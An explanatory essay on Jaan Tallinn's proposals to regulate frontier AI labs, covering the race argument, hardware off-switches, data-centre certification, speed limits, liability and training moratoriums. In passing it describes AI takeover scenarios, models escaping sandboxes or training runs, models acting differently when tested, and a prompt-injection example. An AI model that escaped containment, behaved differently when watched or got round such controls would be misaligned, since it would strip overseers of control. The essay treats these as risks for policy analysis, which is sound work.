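# Jaan Tallinn's proposals for regulating frontier AI labs

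## Why does Tallinn think governments must stop the AI race?

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer, investor and philanthropist who argues that governments must restrain the companies building the most capable AI. He has a degree in theoretical physics from the University of Tartu, according to the World Economic Forum's *Jaan Tallinn*, and was a founding engineer of the file-sharing service Kazaa and the internet phone service Skype. He invested much of his Skype money in technology start-ups and gave some to researchers who study existential risk, the risk that some event wipes out humanity or ruins its future for good. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. He has also served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, according to SCAI's *Jaan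 TALLINN* (2023), a conference biography. Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, traced his first worries about AI to his early investment in DeepMind, the London AI company that now belongs to Google's parent, but Tallinn himself credits the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, which he found in 2007 or 2008.

Tallinn's proposals concern frontier AI labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general AI models. A lab produces a model through a training run, weeks or months of computation in which the model learns from data before anyone uses it. The computing power this takes is called compute, and engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train, according to a co-founder cited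 in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026). Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build more capable AI, which then speeds up the next round of improvement.

### From competition to AI that nobody can unplug

Tallinn set out his argument at length in late April 2026, when the physicist Hsu interviewed him for *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, an episode of the podcast *Manifold*. Until that spring, he said, any lab with a capable model had to release it as fast as it could, because releases bring in the revenue and investment that pay for the next model. A lab that slows down alone drops out of the race, which continues without it. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis once hoped to build a comfortable lead, then stop at some point and use the time to work on safety. By Tallinn's account, that plan failed once OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI entered the race. Talent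 and ideas move so freely between the companies that none of them gets very far ahead.

The same pressure gives each lab a reason to use its current models to build the next ones, since doing so makes it faster. As examples, Tallinn cites AI coding agents, which write software that later training runs depend on, and chip designers, who increasingly use AI to design the next generation of chips. He compares the result to an epidemic, in which more viruses cause more infections and more infections produce more viruses.

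If capability C grows at a rate proportional to its own level, so that dC/dt = kC, then C grows exponentially. If each gain is harder to find than the last, so that dC/dt = kC^a with a between 0 and 1, capability still accelerates, but only as a power of time, which is much slower in the long run. Tallinn gave Hsu no measurements that would show which equation is right. His argument holds in either case because it relies only on the labs' incentives, which will lead them to close the loop as far as they can.

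Tallinn thinks the AI race leads to self-sustaining AI, his term for AI that can maintain and improve itself and its infrastructure without people. He gives the example of an AI company that automates one job after another, eventually including the chief executive's, and continues development with no people left. On a larger scale, robots build and guard data centres, which outcompete farms for land. As more people lose their jobs, the economy caters to them less. Tallinn thinks this particular story is probably not very likely, because it has too many steps, but he tells it because it is easy to follow. He also thinks an AI could take a shortcut and learn to sustain itself without going through the human economy.

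Tallinn disagrees with people who say that humans can always pull the plug on AI. He says they can do so today because AI systems cannot yet build and maintain their own hardware. His comparison is Covid-19, which is still circulating even though humanity more or less tried to pull the plug on it.

This is the most speculative part of the argument. Helping with code and chip design is far from running mines, power stations and chip factories. Tallinn expects AI to progress from one to the other on the general grounds that economic pressure removes people from any process they slow down. He acknowledges the uncertainty, and thinks the time left is probably years, not decades. He avoids giving a probability of catastrophe because he fears it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The closest he came was saying that humanity would be "80% doomed or something" if he gave up working on the problem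 altogether.

The case for outside intervention requires only two premises, not the full scenario. The first is that labs benefit from handing more of AI development to AI, and the second is that a lab that refuses will fall behind rivals that don't. If both hold, the restraint has to come from someone who is not competing. Tallinn's rough spending estimates also support intervention. He put spending on AI infrastructure at about $1 trillion a year and on AI safety work at no more than $1 billion.

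### Four players

Tallinn describes the situation as a game with four players, and he bases his case for state action on what holds each of them back. The AI companies have the technology but, in his view, little free will, because everything they do has to help them release the best model quickly. The US government, the most powerful player, could steer the companies, but it gets most of its economic and competitive advantage from them, and Tallinn considers it both conflicted and unwilling.

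Tallinn admits he knows little about the Chinese government. He says its officials say "very reasonable and adult" things about AI, but he cannot tell what lies behind them. He leaves Chinese AI companies out of the game because he expects the state to decide for them. Hsu, who had just visited AI researchers in Beijing and Shenzhen, found them less convinced than Americans that very powerful AI is close. He also thought that once China's leaders believed in the danger, they would find it easier than Washington to rein in their companies.

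The fourth player is everyone else, which has most of the world's people and economic resources but, Tallinn says, is not paying attention. Its leaders tend to see AI as some electronic services from the United States. He thinks the situation would change quickly if they were as alert to AI as Denmark was to American threats to annex Greenland.

Tallinn wants multiple governments to act because a country that halted alone would be in the same position as a lab that slows down alone. He accepts that a halt needs international coordination and notes that China has at least professed to be open to it. He cites as precedents human cloning, which companies could have sold but the world mostly left alone, and the long effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. He concedes that some of these cases were easier. Cloning never had a trillion dollars a year behind it, and the country with the most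 to lose from a halt in AI is also the one best placed to impose it.

### The Mythos delay

In spring 2026, Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos, its top model, despite the incentive Tallinn describes. Tallinn welcomed the delay and told Hsu it was the first serious counterexample to his view that companies will not regulate themselves. He hoped that one company's restraint would ease the pressure on the others.

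The delay counts against the strong version of the race argument, in which labs have no choice. It is weaker evidence against the version that matters for self-sustaining AI. A lab could delay every release and still use each model to build the next one, start new training runs, and pursue recursive self-improvement at full speed. The Mythos delay would refute Tallinn only if Anthropic had slowed its development while its rivals kept going.

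Statements from people inside the labs since then mostly support him. In September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported on a post by Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Anthropic was then weeks away from selling shares to the public, and some readers took the post for fear marketing. The post is therefore weak evidence about the size of the risk, but it is better evidence about the race because Anthropic kept building AI systems.

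Lab leaders who want to slow down also tend to ask that everyone slow down together. Tallinn often points out that Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both called for some kind of slowdown at Davos in January 2026. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that a cap on that measure alone would push labs towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that may be riskier, according to Dina. So even labs willing to discuss a common limit disagree about what to limit, and neither can make the other comply.

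Tallinn does not take every lab leader's warning about AI at face value. He says that admitting the danger helps leaders recruit, because many talented researchers believe in it too, but he still thinks many of the leaders mean it. In December, he told the BBC that training should stop, and he pointed to the Trump administration's blocking of the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models as a sign of progress.

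### An investor in the race

An obvious objection is that Tallinn helped to pay for the race he wants to stop. He invested in DeepMind and was one of its directors, according to LCFI's *jaan tallinn*, and Kahn lists him among the early backers of OpenAI. Amodei approached him for money in early 2021, according to Forbes.kz's Russian-language profile, *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Tallinn then led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million. His stake is now reportedly worth about $18 billion (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*).

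Tallinn originally invested in AI companies because he thought they would find investors anyway, and it was better for the money to come from someone who worried about the outcome. He wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", he said in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, and hoped to steer the technology towards safety from within. By the time of the interview, he had put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups and had concluded that "Plan A failed". The people he had backed worried in private but avoided any public step that would address the problem.

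Critics have questioned Tallinn's investment in Anthropic. In a written exchange with him, one argued that investing in a lab signals approval of its existence and makes it harder to speak out against the lab later, and that people worried about AI risk should have agreed not to help start another such company. Tallinn accepted the point about approval, writing that it had given him pause at the time and had led another prospective investor to decline. But he doubted that refusing would have changed much. He thought Anthropic's founders could have raised the same sum elsewhere, perhaps on better terms, and that the world would not obviously be better if he had said no.

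Tallinn's one concession was that having safety-minded investors may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff. If talented researchers prefer leaders who take the danger seriously, then the backing of a well-known safety funder helped Anthropic in a way that ordinary venture capital could not. Anthropic is also, by Tallinn's own account, one of the companies whose arrival ended Hassabis's hope of a lead large enough to leave time for safety work. Tallinn may be right that his money made no difference, but it is harder to defend the claim that his involvement made none.

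Tallinn also defends his investments in AI by saying that he spends the proceeds on making it safe. His giving rises with his wealth, and he thinks the world needs it most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares pay best. His grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund grew from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he says these leave out about half of his giving. These sums are small beside his $18 billion stake, but the stake was worth far less then and was hard to sell. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 should make it easier for him to turn shares into grants, which makes his defence easier to check.

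Tallinn now claims very little influence over Anthropic from within. He turned down a seat on its board because he saw a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute. Each investor's influence shrank as the company grew, and he told Hsu that he had played no direct part in the Mythos delay. He said he cannot make a company do something it does not want to do. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and another early investor, attended Anthropic's board meetings without a vote. He too has worried in public that the company is moving too fast for society to control, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026).

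This weakens the case for having invested and strengthens the case for government action. If the person who led a lab's first big funding round cannot slow it down, concerned shareholders are no substitute for law. However, the evidence is weaker than it could be, because Tallinn declined the board seat, the strongest means of influence he was offered, and nobody knows what a determined director might have achieved.

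Tallinn's wealth also raises a question of motive, but his financial interest seems to run mostly against the halt he is asking for. Much of Anthropic's value presumably rests on models that it has not trained yet, so a halt could cost him a great deal. Some critics, as Dina notes, dismiss the industry's calls for rules as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead, and a halt that left existing models on sale might still suit whoever had the best ones.

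### From research grants to public pressure

Tallinn has changed his own strategy in line with this argument. When he began, about seventeen years ago, he mostly funded a few small research groups and tried to get universities to take the subject seriously. He now doubts that such research has a clearly positive effect, because many techniques that safety researchers developed also helped the labs build more capable models. He turned to legislators, directly and through the Future of Life Institute, hoping for rules like those that govern other industries. He told Hsu that this effort has made little progress with the current US administration.

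Tallinn now puts more weight on public demand, which would make it easier for politicians to act. The obstacle is that people in the West dislike AI without thinking about it much. As he puts it, they call AI bad when asked about it but don't mention it when asked what is bad. He thinks campaigners should say what they are actually afraid of, even though job losses might seem an easier cause and some of his allies have argued for starting with such nearby worries. His reason is that a government could deal with the effects on jobs and still leave the race running.

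## What rules would Tallinn put on the labs?

In 2019, well before ChatGPT, Tallinn argued in a Palladium interview, *‘We Might Need to Regulate Concentrated Computing Power’*, that governments should prepare to regulate large concentrations of computing power as they regulate nuclear materials. He considered algorithms very hard to regulate, but a big data centre is hard to hide because satellites can give outsiders some idea of how many processors it holds and how much energy they draw. Policy researchers now use the term "compute governance" for regulating AI through the chips and data centres it needs.

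Tallinn was asking only for the ability to impose rules later, if things started to get out of hand. He also admitted that an inspector cannot learn what processors are running by counting them. His interviewer, Wolf Tivy, pointed out that Facebook and Google already used enormous computing power for other purposes, so a rule based on size alone would catch a lot of ordinary business. Much of what Tallinn has proposed since would let regulators see or control what happens inside data centres.

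### Six priorities

In 2024, on the podcast Manifold, Hsu asked Tallinn to imagine that the next five years had gone as well as possible and to say what had happened. Tallinn answered with six priorities from a page on his website: data centre certification, speed limits, liability laws, labelling requirements, veto committees and global off-switches. The page also helps to guide his giving, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund refers its grant assessors to it. It lists ideas he thinks are worth developing and is far from a draft law. In the interview he gave most of the items only a sentence or two, and he did not say which body would enforce any of them.

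Under data centre certification, labs could train frontier models only in facilities certified to guarantee certain "invariants", properties that hold whatever the model does. Tallinn would like the hardware to enforce some of them.

Tallinn worries that a model could escape during training. He thinks society has plenty of experience regulating how people use a technology, but much less regulating a process in which a data centre feeds electricity and data into a black box for months. The data include descriptions of the kinds of computer system on which the model is being trained, and passages that could prompt it to simulate a character intent on hacking those systems. GPT-4 had helped Tallinn configure his own firewall, so it already had some of the relevant knowledge. He called the scenario pure speculation, but objected that nobody could guarantee it wasn't happening.

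One guarantee that interests him is a limit on the number of sequential steps through which a system's internal state can develop during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Fewer steps would presumably give the system less room to form and carry out a plan. But labs now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for finishing long tasks, so a certificate would have to cover that stage too. In April 2026 Tallinn told Manifold that existing AI systems had several times escaped from sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them. That makes his worry less speculative than it was in 2024, though escaping a sandbox is much easier than taking over the data centre during a training run.

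A national regulator could issue the certificates, or accredit inspectors to do so. Tallinn is also helping to fund similar inspections that don't need a government. The Survival and Flourishing Fund advertises a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which frontier labs help examine one another under independent supervision. Before a model's release, inspectors would look for security risks, such as leaks from the lab or an AI escaping its sandbox. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million, and will add one dollar for every two that other donors give, up to another $5 million. The prize could show whether such inspections work, but it cannot force a lab to accept them.

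### The off-switch

A global off-switch would let people shut down advanced AI hardware everywhere in an emergency. Tallinn borrows his version from synthetic biology, where scientists make an engineered organism depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, so that it dies if it escapes. AI chips would similarly depend on a steady supply of short, signed digital messages called tokens.

An authority would hold a secret key and sign each token with it. A protected part of the chip, called a secure enclave, would check the signature using a matching public key, which can verify signatures but cannot produce them. The chip would work as long as valid tokens arrived, and the enclave would turn off the rest of the chip when they stopped. If each token lasted an hour, a 90-day training run would need 2,160 of them, and no chip would run for more than an hour after the authority stopped sending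 them. An AI that cut its chips off from the authority would shut itself down, because the chips would no longer receive tokens.

Tallinn told Hsu that this was "totally implementable" but only a high-level sketch. The policy essay Keep the Future Human describes a similar scheme, in which each licence covers a set amount of training or use, after which the model needs a new one. If the amounts are small, the authority can turn a model off by withholding the next licence.

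Engineers have begun work on the parts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Application Announcement* (2024) invited proposals for chips that enforce rules about their own use. A secure processor would check instructions before the main processor ran them, and the chip would disable itself if it detected tampering. Several parties would jointly control updates to the rules. The chip could also cap the size of a training run or refuse any large computation without a valid licence. According to the fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), Tallinn supplied $2.7 million of the $4.1 million that the round expected to pay out, and the Future of Life Institute gave another $1 million. Separately, he gave $500,000 that year to a company called Saturn Data for prototypes, as the fund's *Initiative Committee* records.

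Consumer hardware already has simpler mechanisms of this kind. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* cites iPhones, which try to block apps from outside Apple's store, and Nvidia graphics cards that limit cryptocurrency mining. AI chips would face much better equipped attackers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund accepts that a state could probably break into some of them, and aims only to make each attack too expensive to repeat across the tens of thousands of chips that a frontier training run needs. The scheme would not cover chips already in use unless their makers could add the mechanism afterwards.

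Agreeing on who controls the switch looks harder than building it. If one government held the key, it could switch off every other country's AI, which its rivals would never accept. If every token needed the signatures of all the major powers, any one of them could stop AI everywhere. If one signature were enough, no government could stop another. Tallinn's sketch doesn't choose among these arrangements, though the choice determines whether the switch would be global. The switch would also have to be in place before an AI could build its own chips, as Tallinn fears one might, because the AI would build them without the enclave.

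### Speed, blame and labels

Tallinn's proposed speed limit would cap how fast an AI system may run, not how fast labs may improve it. He told Hsu that AI could think a million times faster than people, who would then seem like plants to it. At that speed, an AI could do about 2,700 years of human thinking in a day. No supervisor could follow what such a system was doing, let alone step in.

Like the off-switch, the cap could be built into the chip. Keep the Future Human suggests enforcing it by allowing each chip only a fixed list of connections. Regulators would then have to check the hardware rather than the model. But a cap limits each copy of a model, not the number of copies, so a lab could run a million slow copies side by side and lose very little on work that divides easily. The cap would still help with tasks where each step depends on the one before, such as a negotiation or a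 cyberattack that adapts to its target's defences.

Tallinn proposes to "back propagate" liability to the place where the problem is easiest to fix. The phrase comes from machine learning. When a neural network makes a mistake, the backpropagation algorithm works backwards from the error to find how much each part of the network contributed, and training then adjusts those parts. Courts would similarly work backwards from the harm, along the chain of companies between the person harmed and the lab.

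Suppose a shop uses a customer service agent that a software firm built on a lab's model. A fraudster hides instructions in an email, the agent obeys them, and the shop loses $2 million in refunds. If the software firm let the agent approve refunds of any size, the firm should pay, because it could have prevented the loss cheaply by setting a limit. But if the model obeys hidden instructions in every product built on it, the lab should pay, even though it never dealt with the shop. The lab might repair the model once for $1 million, whereas 500 firms each buying a $20,000 filter would spend $10 million.

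This rule suits ordinary harms, and it gives labs a reason to fix faults that their customers cannot see. It would do much less to prevent the disaster that worries Tallinn most. Courts act after the damage, victims have to prove what caused it, no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and extinction would leave nobody to bring a case. Liability could still help indirectly if insurers demanded precautions or if courts punished near misses severely, but a lab that expects to win the race may treat possible lawsuits as one more cost.

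Tallinn called labelling the easiest of the six. It would keep people from mistaking AI output for human output. A consumer regulator could enforce it against companies that provide AI services, although people running a model on their own machines could remove the labels. Labels would make impersonation and fraud harder but would not slow a training run.

### Vetoes and licences

Tallinn described veto committees to Hsu only as a more complicated idea about governance. The basic idea is a body that could block a dangerous AI project, because a lab in a race has strong reasons to approve its own plans. To bind a lab that disagreed, a committee would need legal authority, a right to see the plans before training started, and members the lab could not replace.

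A committee would also need some basis for refusing projects. Tallinn has shown interest in a British research programme in which AI systems would produce proofs of what they were going to do, and simple software would check the proofs. The committee could refuse any project that came without such a proof. Nobody has shown that this works for systems as complicated as frontier models.

Three of the six priorities closely resemble licences, though none is called one. Lawfare describes a possible system in which a developer needs a single licence before starting frontier development and must meet conditions throughout training and release to keep it. Data centre certification amounts to a licence for the premises, and a veto committee with legal powers would decide whether to license the project. The off-switch's tokens would work as a licence that expires every hour or so. The explicit proposal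 for a "valid license" to run large computations appears instead in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's call for chip research. Tallinn's funding suggests that he thinks the option is worth having, but not necessarily that governments should adopt it.

### Deciding which models to cover

Any of these rules needs a way to separate frontier models from the rest, and many proposals use training compute. A common estimate is

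training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and training tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from (unrelated to the signed tokens of the off-switch). For each training token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve that prediction. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

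The campaign group ControlAI proposes requiring a licence for training runs above 10^25 FLOP, a threshold low enough to cover this model, which 10^26 would miss. ControlAI would also license data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. A data centre at that threshold would take more than 28 years to train the model even at full use, so this licence would cover data centres far smaller than those labs now need. That could stop a developer from spreading a large run over many small sites.

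The result also depends on what the rule counts. If the lab spent another 2 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, and the same model would cross the higher threshold. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that rules designed around ever larger pretraining runs would fail if progress came from elsewhere. That warning applies to any rule that ignores the later stages of training, although the paper's suggestion that the pretraining era was ending now looks wrong.

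The Anthropic co-founder said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A bigger problem, then, is that a rule with that threshold would have missed most of a leading lab's models that year. The statement gives only an upper limit, so it does not show how many would have crossed 10^25. Regulators could lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, but each reduction would cover more developers, including some far behind the frontier.

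Measuring the model instead of the computation has its own problems. Dina reported that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who objected to a cap on text prediction, also noted that a lab could make its score look worse without weakening the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose avoiding both measures by writing rules for large AI developers, whatever models they train. This approach fits Tallinn's account of the race, in which the danger comes from what a company does over many training runs. It fits his data centre rules less well, because a certificate for a building also binds a small newcomer who rents space there, so a sensible law might use both triggers.

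### Too soft or too heavy?

The most detailed criticism of the six priorities came in 2025 from someone who shares Tallinn's fears. In the same written exchange that covered Tallinn's investment in Anthropic, the critic argued that the list puts little or no pressure on AI companies. The critic thought labelling was worthwhile but wouldn't change how labs behave, and that liability was a good idea but lobbying had made such laws harder to pass. The critic also thought certification, speed limits and the off-switch were so complicated that labs could go along with the process for years, then undermine it once it stopped being useful to them.

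The critic was harshest about veto committees, saying they would create a false sense of security. In the critic's view, supposedly independent boards, trusts and safety institutes had repeatedly failed to carry out their mandates because companies and governments influenced, restructured or overruled them. The critic preferred to support people who were already organising, such as residents trying to block data centre construction and the tax breaks that go with it.

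Tallinn replied, without defending the list, that the page was more than a year old and badly needed an update. He thanked the critic and said he had passed the comments on to the people drafting a new version. He was conceding that the page was old, not necessarily that its contents were wrong. He has since funded work in both directions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists just over $1 million from him in 2026 for PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to frontier training, and $274,000 for TamperSec, which works on hardware security for verifying AI.

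The critic is right about committees that depend on the goodwill of the companies they oversee, though a committee with statutory powers would be different. The case against the hardware proposals is less convincing. Local campaigns can delay a data centre, but the company can build it in another state or country. The campaigns also target the same physical bottleneck that Tallinn pointed to in 2019, but they don't give anyone a say over what runs in the data centres that do get built.

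Other critics fear that such controls, if they worked, would concentrate power. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) attacked an earlier plan, many of whose authors had links to OpenAI and Google, for regulating frontier models. The paper argued that people with full access to a powerful model have far more power than those who can use it only through a restricted service, and that strict controls would leave very few people with full access. Certification could have this effect if only the richest labs could afford it, and the off-switch would give enormous power to whoever signed the tokens.

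In 2019, when Tivy suggested that the state might have to take charge of AI development, Tallinn gave a qualified answer, "to the degree that you trust government entities". But he also thinks that power over AI is already concentrated. In 2026 he repeated to Manifold a friend's remark that the people who will decide the world's future would fit in an elevator. If so, the fair comparison is between a few executives who answer mainly to investors and a few officials who answer to a law. The officials are safer only if the law limits them too.

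*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* offers some tests for such a law, including that it should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, should not slow the spread of existing AI, and should not create an apparatus likely to concentrate power in a few companies. Data centre certification does well on the first two, since it applies to frontier training and leaves finished models alone. A speed limit fails the second, because it would slow the models that people already use. The off-switch could pass the third only if no single company or government could control the key, and Tallinn has left open who would control it.

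## When does Tallinn want training to stop, and what would let it resume?

Most of Tallinn's six priorities would let frontier training continue under supervision, but he has also backed three calls to stop some or all of it. The Future of Life Institute issued two, an open letter in March 2023 and a statement in October 2025. Tallinn made the third himself in December 2026, calling for a moratorium that would halt the training of new models but leave existing ones in use.

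### Three calls to stop

In the 2023 letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the institute asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The institute called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly.

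The labs did not pause. Tallinn told Hsu in 2026 that the institute had wanted to give society time to react to GPT-4, and that its people had argued about the wording. They settled on six months partly to make it "very legible" that no pause was feasible without government intervention. By this account, the organisers expected the labs not to comply.

A six-month pause is a better test than an indefinite halt because it is such a small request. But a lab might also refuse because it disagrees about the danger. The labs have since trained many models stronger than GPT-4 without a catastrophe, so they have a case on that narrow point. Tallinn also gave this explanation three years later, though the letter's appeal to governments fits it.

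Anthropic has since come closer to a voluntary pause. In November 2026 it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and promised to wait longer if its safety work was not ready, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It also moved staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This is stronger evidence against Tallinn's claim than the Mythos delay, because Anthropic held back training as well as a release. Still, the six-week minimum is about a quarter of the pause proposed in the 2023 letter, and Anthropic can end the delay whenever it likes.

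In the 2025 statement, the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. This is a different threshold from the one in the 2023 letter. Nobody can be sure before a training run whether the result will be superintelligent, so a lab could keep training under this ban as long as it could plausibly say that its next model would not be.

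Tallinn's December call has no such loophole. He told the BBC that AI is helping to build more AI and, as Dina quotes him, "That process needs to stop." The Express Tribune's *Anthropic investor warns AI could cause human extinction within years* (2026) reports that he wants governments to halt training temporarily while they and researchers develop stronger safeguards and study the risks of more advanced systems. Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) describes the purpose more loosely, as giving people time to prepare to take the next steps with more caution and awareness.

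| | 2023 letter | 2025 statement | December 2026 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose demand | Future of Life Institute | Future of Life Institute | Tallinn |
| What would stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence | Training of new models |
| For how long | At least six months | Until both conditions hold | Temporarily, with no length given |
| Who would enforce it | Labs, or governments if labs refused | Not specified | Governments |
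| What would end it | The deadline, with audited safety rules in place | Scientific consensus and public support | Better safeguards and more study, with no test for either |

Of the three demands, the 2026 call covers the most training and puts governments in charge from the start, but it is the vaguest about what would let training resume. The published accounts of the interview also mention no threshold in compute or ability below which training could continue. Read literally, "new models" includes a hospital's program for reading X-rays, which Tallinn presumably does not mean to stop.

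It is also unclear when a model counts as new. If Tallinn's moratorium stopped only new pretraining runs, labs could still use reinforcement learning to make their existing models much more capable. If it stopped all training, it would also prevent repairs, such as training a model to refuse a newly discovered kind of misuse. A workable law would need an exception for repairs, and labs would have a strong incentive to interpret it broadly.

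### Showing safety before scaling

All three demands rest on the principle that developers should show that a more powerful system will be safe before they build it. In most industries the proof comes later. A drug company, for example, may make a new drug in its laboratory but must test it before selling it. Tallinn wants AI developers to provide proof earlier because he thinks building the system is itself dangerous.

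His reason is that developers grow AI rather than build it. An engineer who designs a bridge knows what each part is for, whereas a lab sets up a training process and then examines what comes out. Tallinn told Hsu that the labs' evaluations assess a "new alien that has stepped out of the machine". By then the training run is over, and anything that could go wrong during it may already have happened. This is why he told Manifold in 2024 that nobody could guarantee a model wasn't trying to escape.

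What would count as proof? Ordinary testing has a statistical limit. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

To show that a model misbehaves less than once in a million tasks, a lab would need about 3 million tests with no failures. Even then, the result holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects that assumption to weaken as coming models become more aware of when someone is testing or training them (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

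Tests can also only be run on a finished model, but the principle requires evidence before the model exists. Labs can partly solve this by extrapolating from smaller models. They can forecast quite well how accurately a larger model will predict text, but they are much worse at forecasting what it will be able to do, which is what matters for safety.

This background helps explain Tallinn's interest in mathematical proof. A proof covers every case, including those that no tester thought of. But it requires precise descriptions of the system, its surroundings, and the harm to rule out. An engineer might manage this for software that balances a power grid. For a general assistant that talks to millions of people, nobody knows how to write "does no serious harm" in a form that a computer could check.

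It might be possible to prove something more modest, that a model in training has no route to the outside network. Computer scientists have proved for small operating system kernels, the innermost part of a computer's software, that one program cannot interfere with another except through permitted channels. A data centre built on such software could guarantee the model's isolation, as long as the hardware works as its makers describe. That would answer the worry Tallinn raised in 2024 and suit his plan for certified data centres, though it would not prove anything about how the model behaves after the lab releases it.

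So a lab might have to prove at least two things, that the training run is contained and that the finished model is safe, and one is much harder to prove than the other. Tallinn has not said which proof would end the moratorium, how strong the evidence would have to be, or who would judge it. The 2025 statement gives scientific consensus as the standard, but the institute did not say whose agreement counts or how much dissent it would tolerate. If the moratorium can end only with a full proof that the finished model is safe, it could last for decades, and calling it temporary would be misleading.

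### Narrower limits from inside the labs

In the two weeks before Tallinn's interview, senior people at Anthropic and OpenAI published limits of their own. Amodei had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that labs must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the labs, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

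Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model, a lab could not use that model to help build later ones. Tallinn uses the same phrase to mean a limit on how fast an AI runs. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of Amodei's limit, which he says may get longer. He says even a short wait prevents a lab from immediately using a new model to build its successor.

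A waiting period after each new model would delay progress less than it sounds, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how fast AI might take off. A 60-day wait after each new model delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the total delay grows linearly with the length of the wait, gaining one year would take a wait of about six months after every model. The exact figures depend on a speculative forecast, but the argument that access to the previous model limits the delay is sound.

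The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that the labs need to stop rather than slow down, a position close to Tallinn's. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the labs to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's 14 days to slowing to 85. The comparison assumes that nobody can see the edge coming, but Amodei's embedded evaluators and audits are meant to detect the danger in advance. Whether stopping is the only sane choice depends on how well they would work.

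Pachocki proposed a limit that depends on the model itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that labs should compare their models by how well they predict text. The standard measure is pretraining loss,

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(i),

where N is the number of tokens in a sample the model has not seen and p(i) is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L, if the logarithms are natural ones. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. Lower is better.

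Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" when loss on OpenAI's measure reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supports common limits, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

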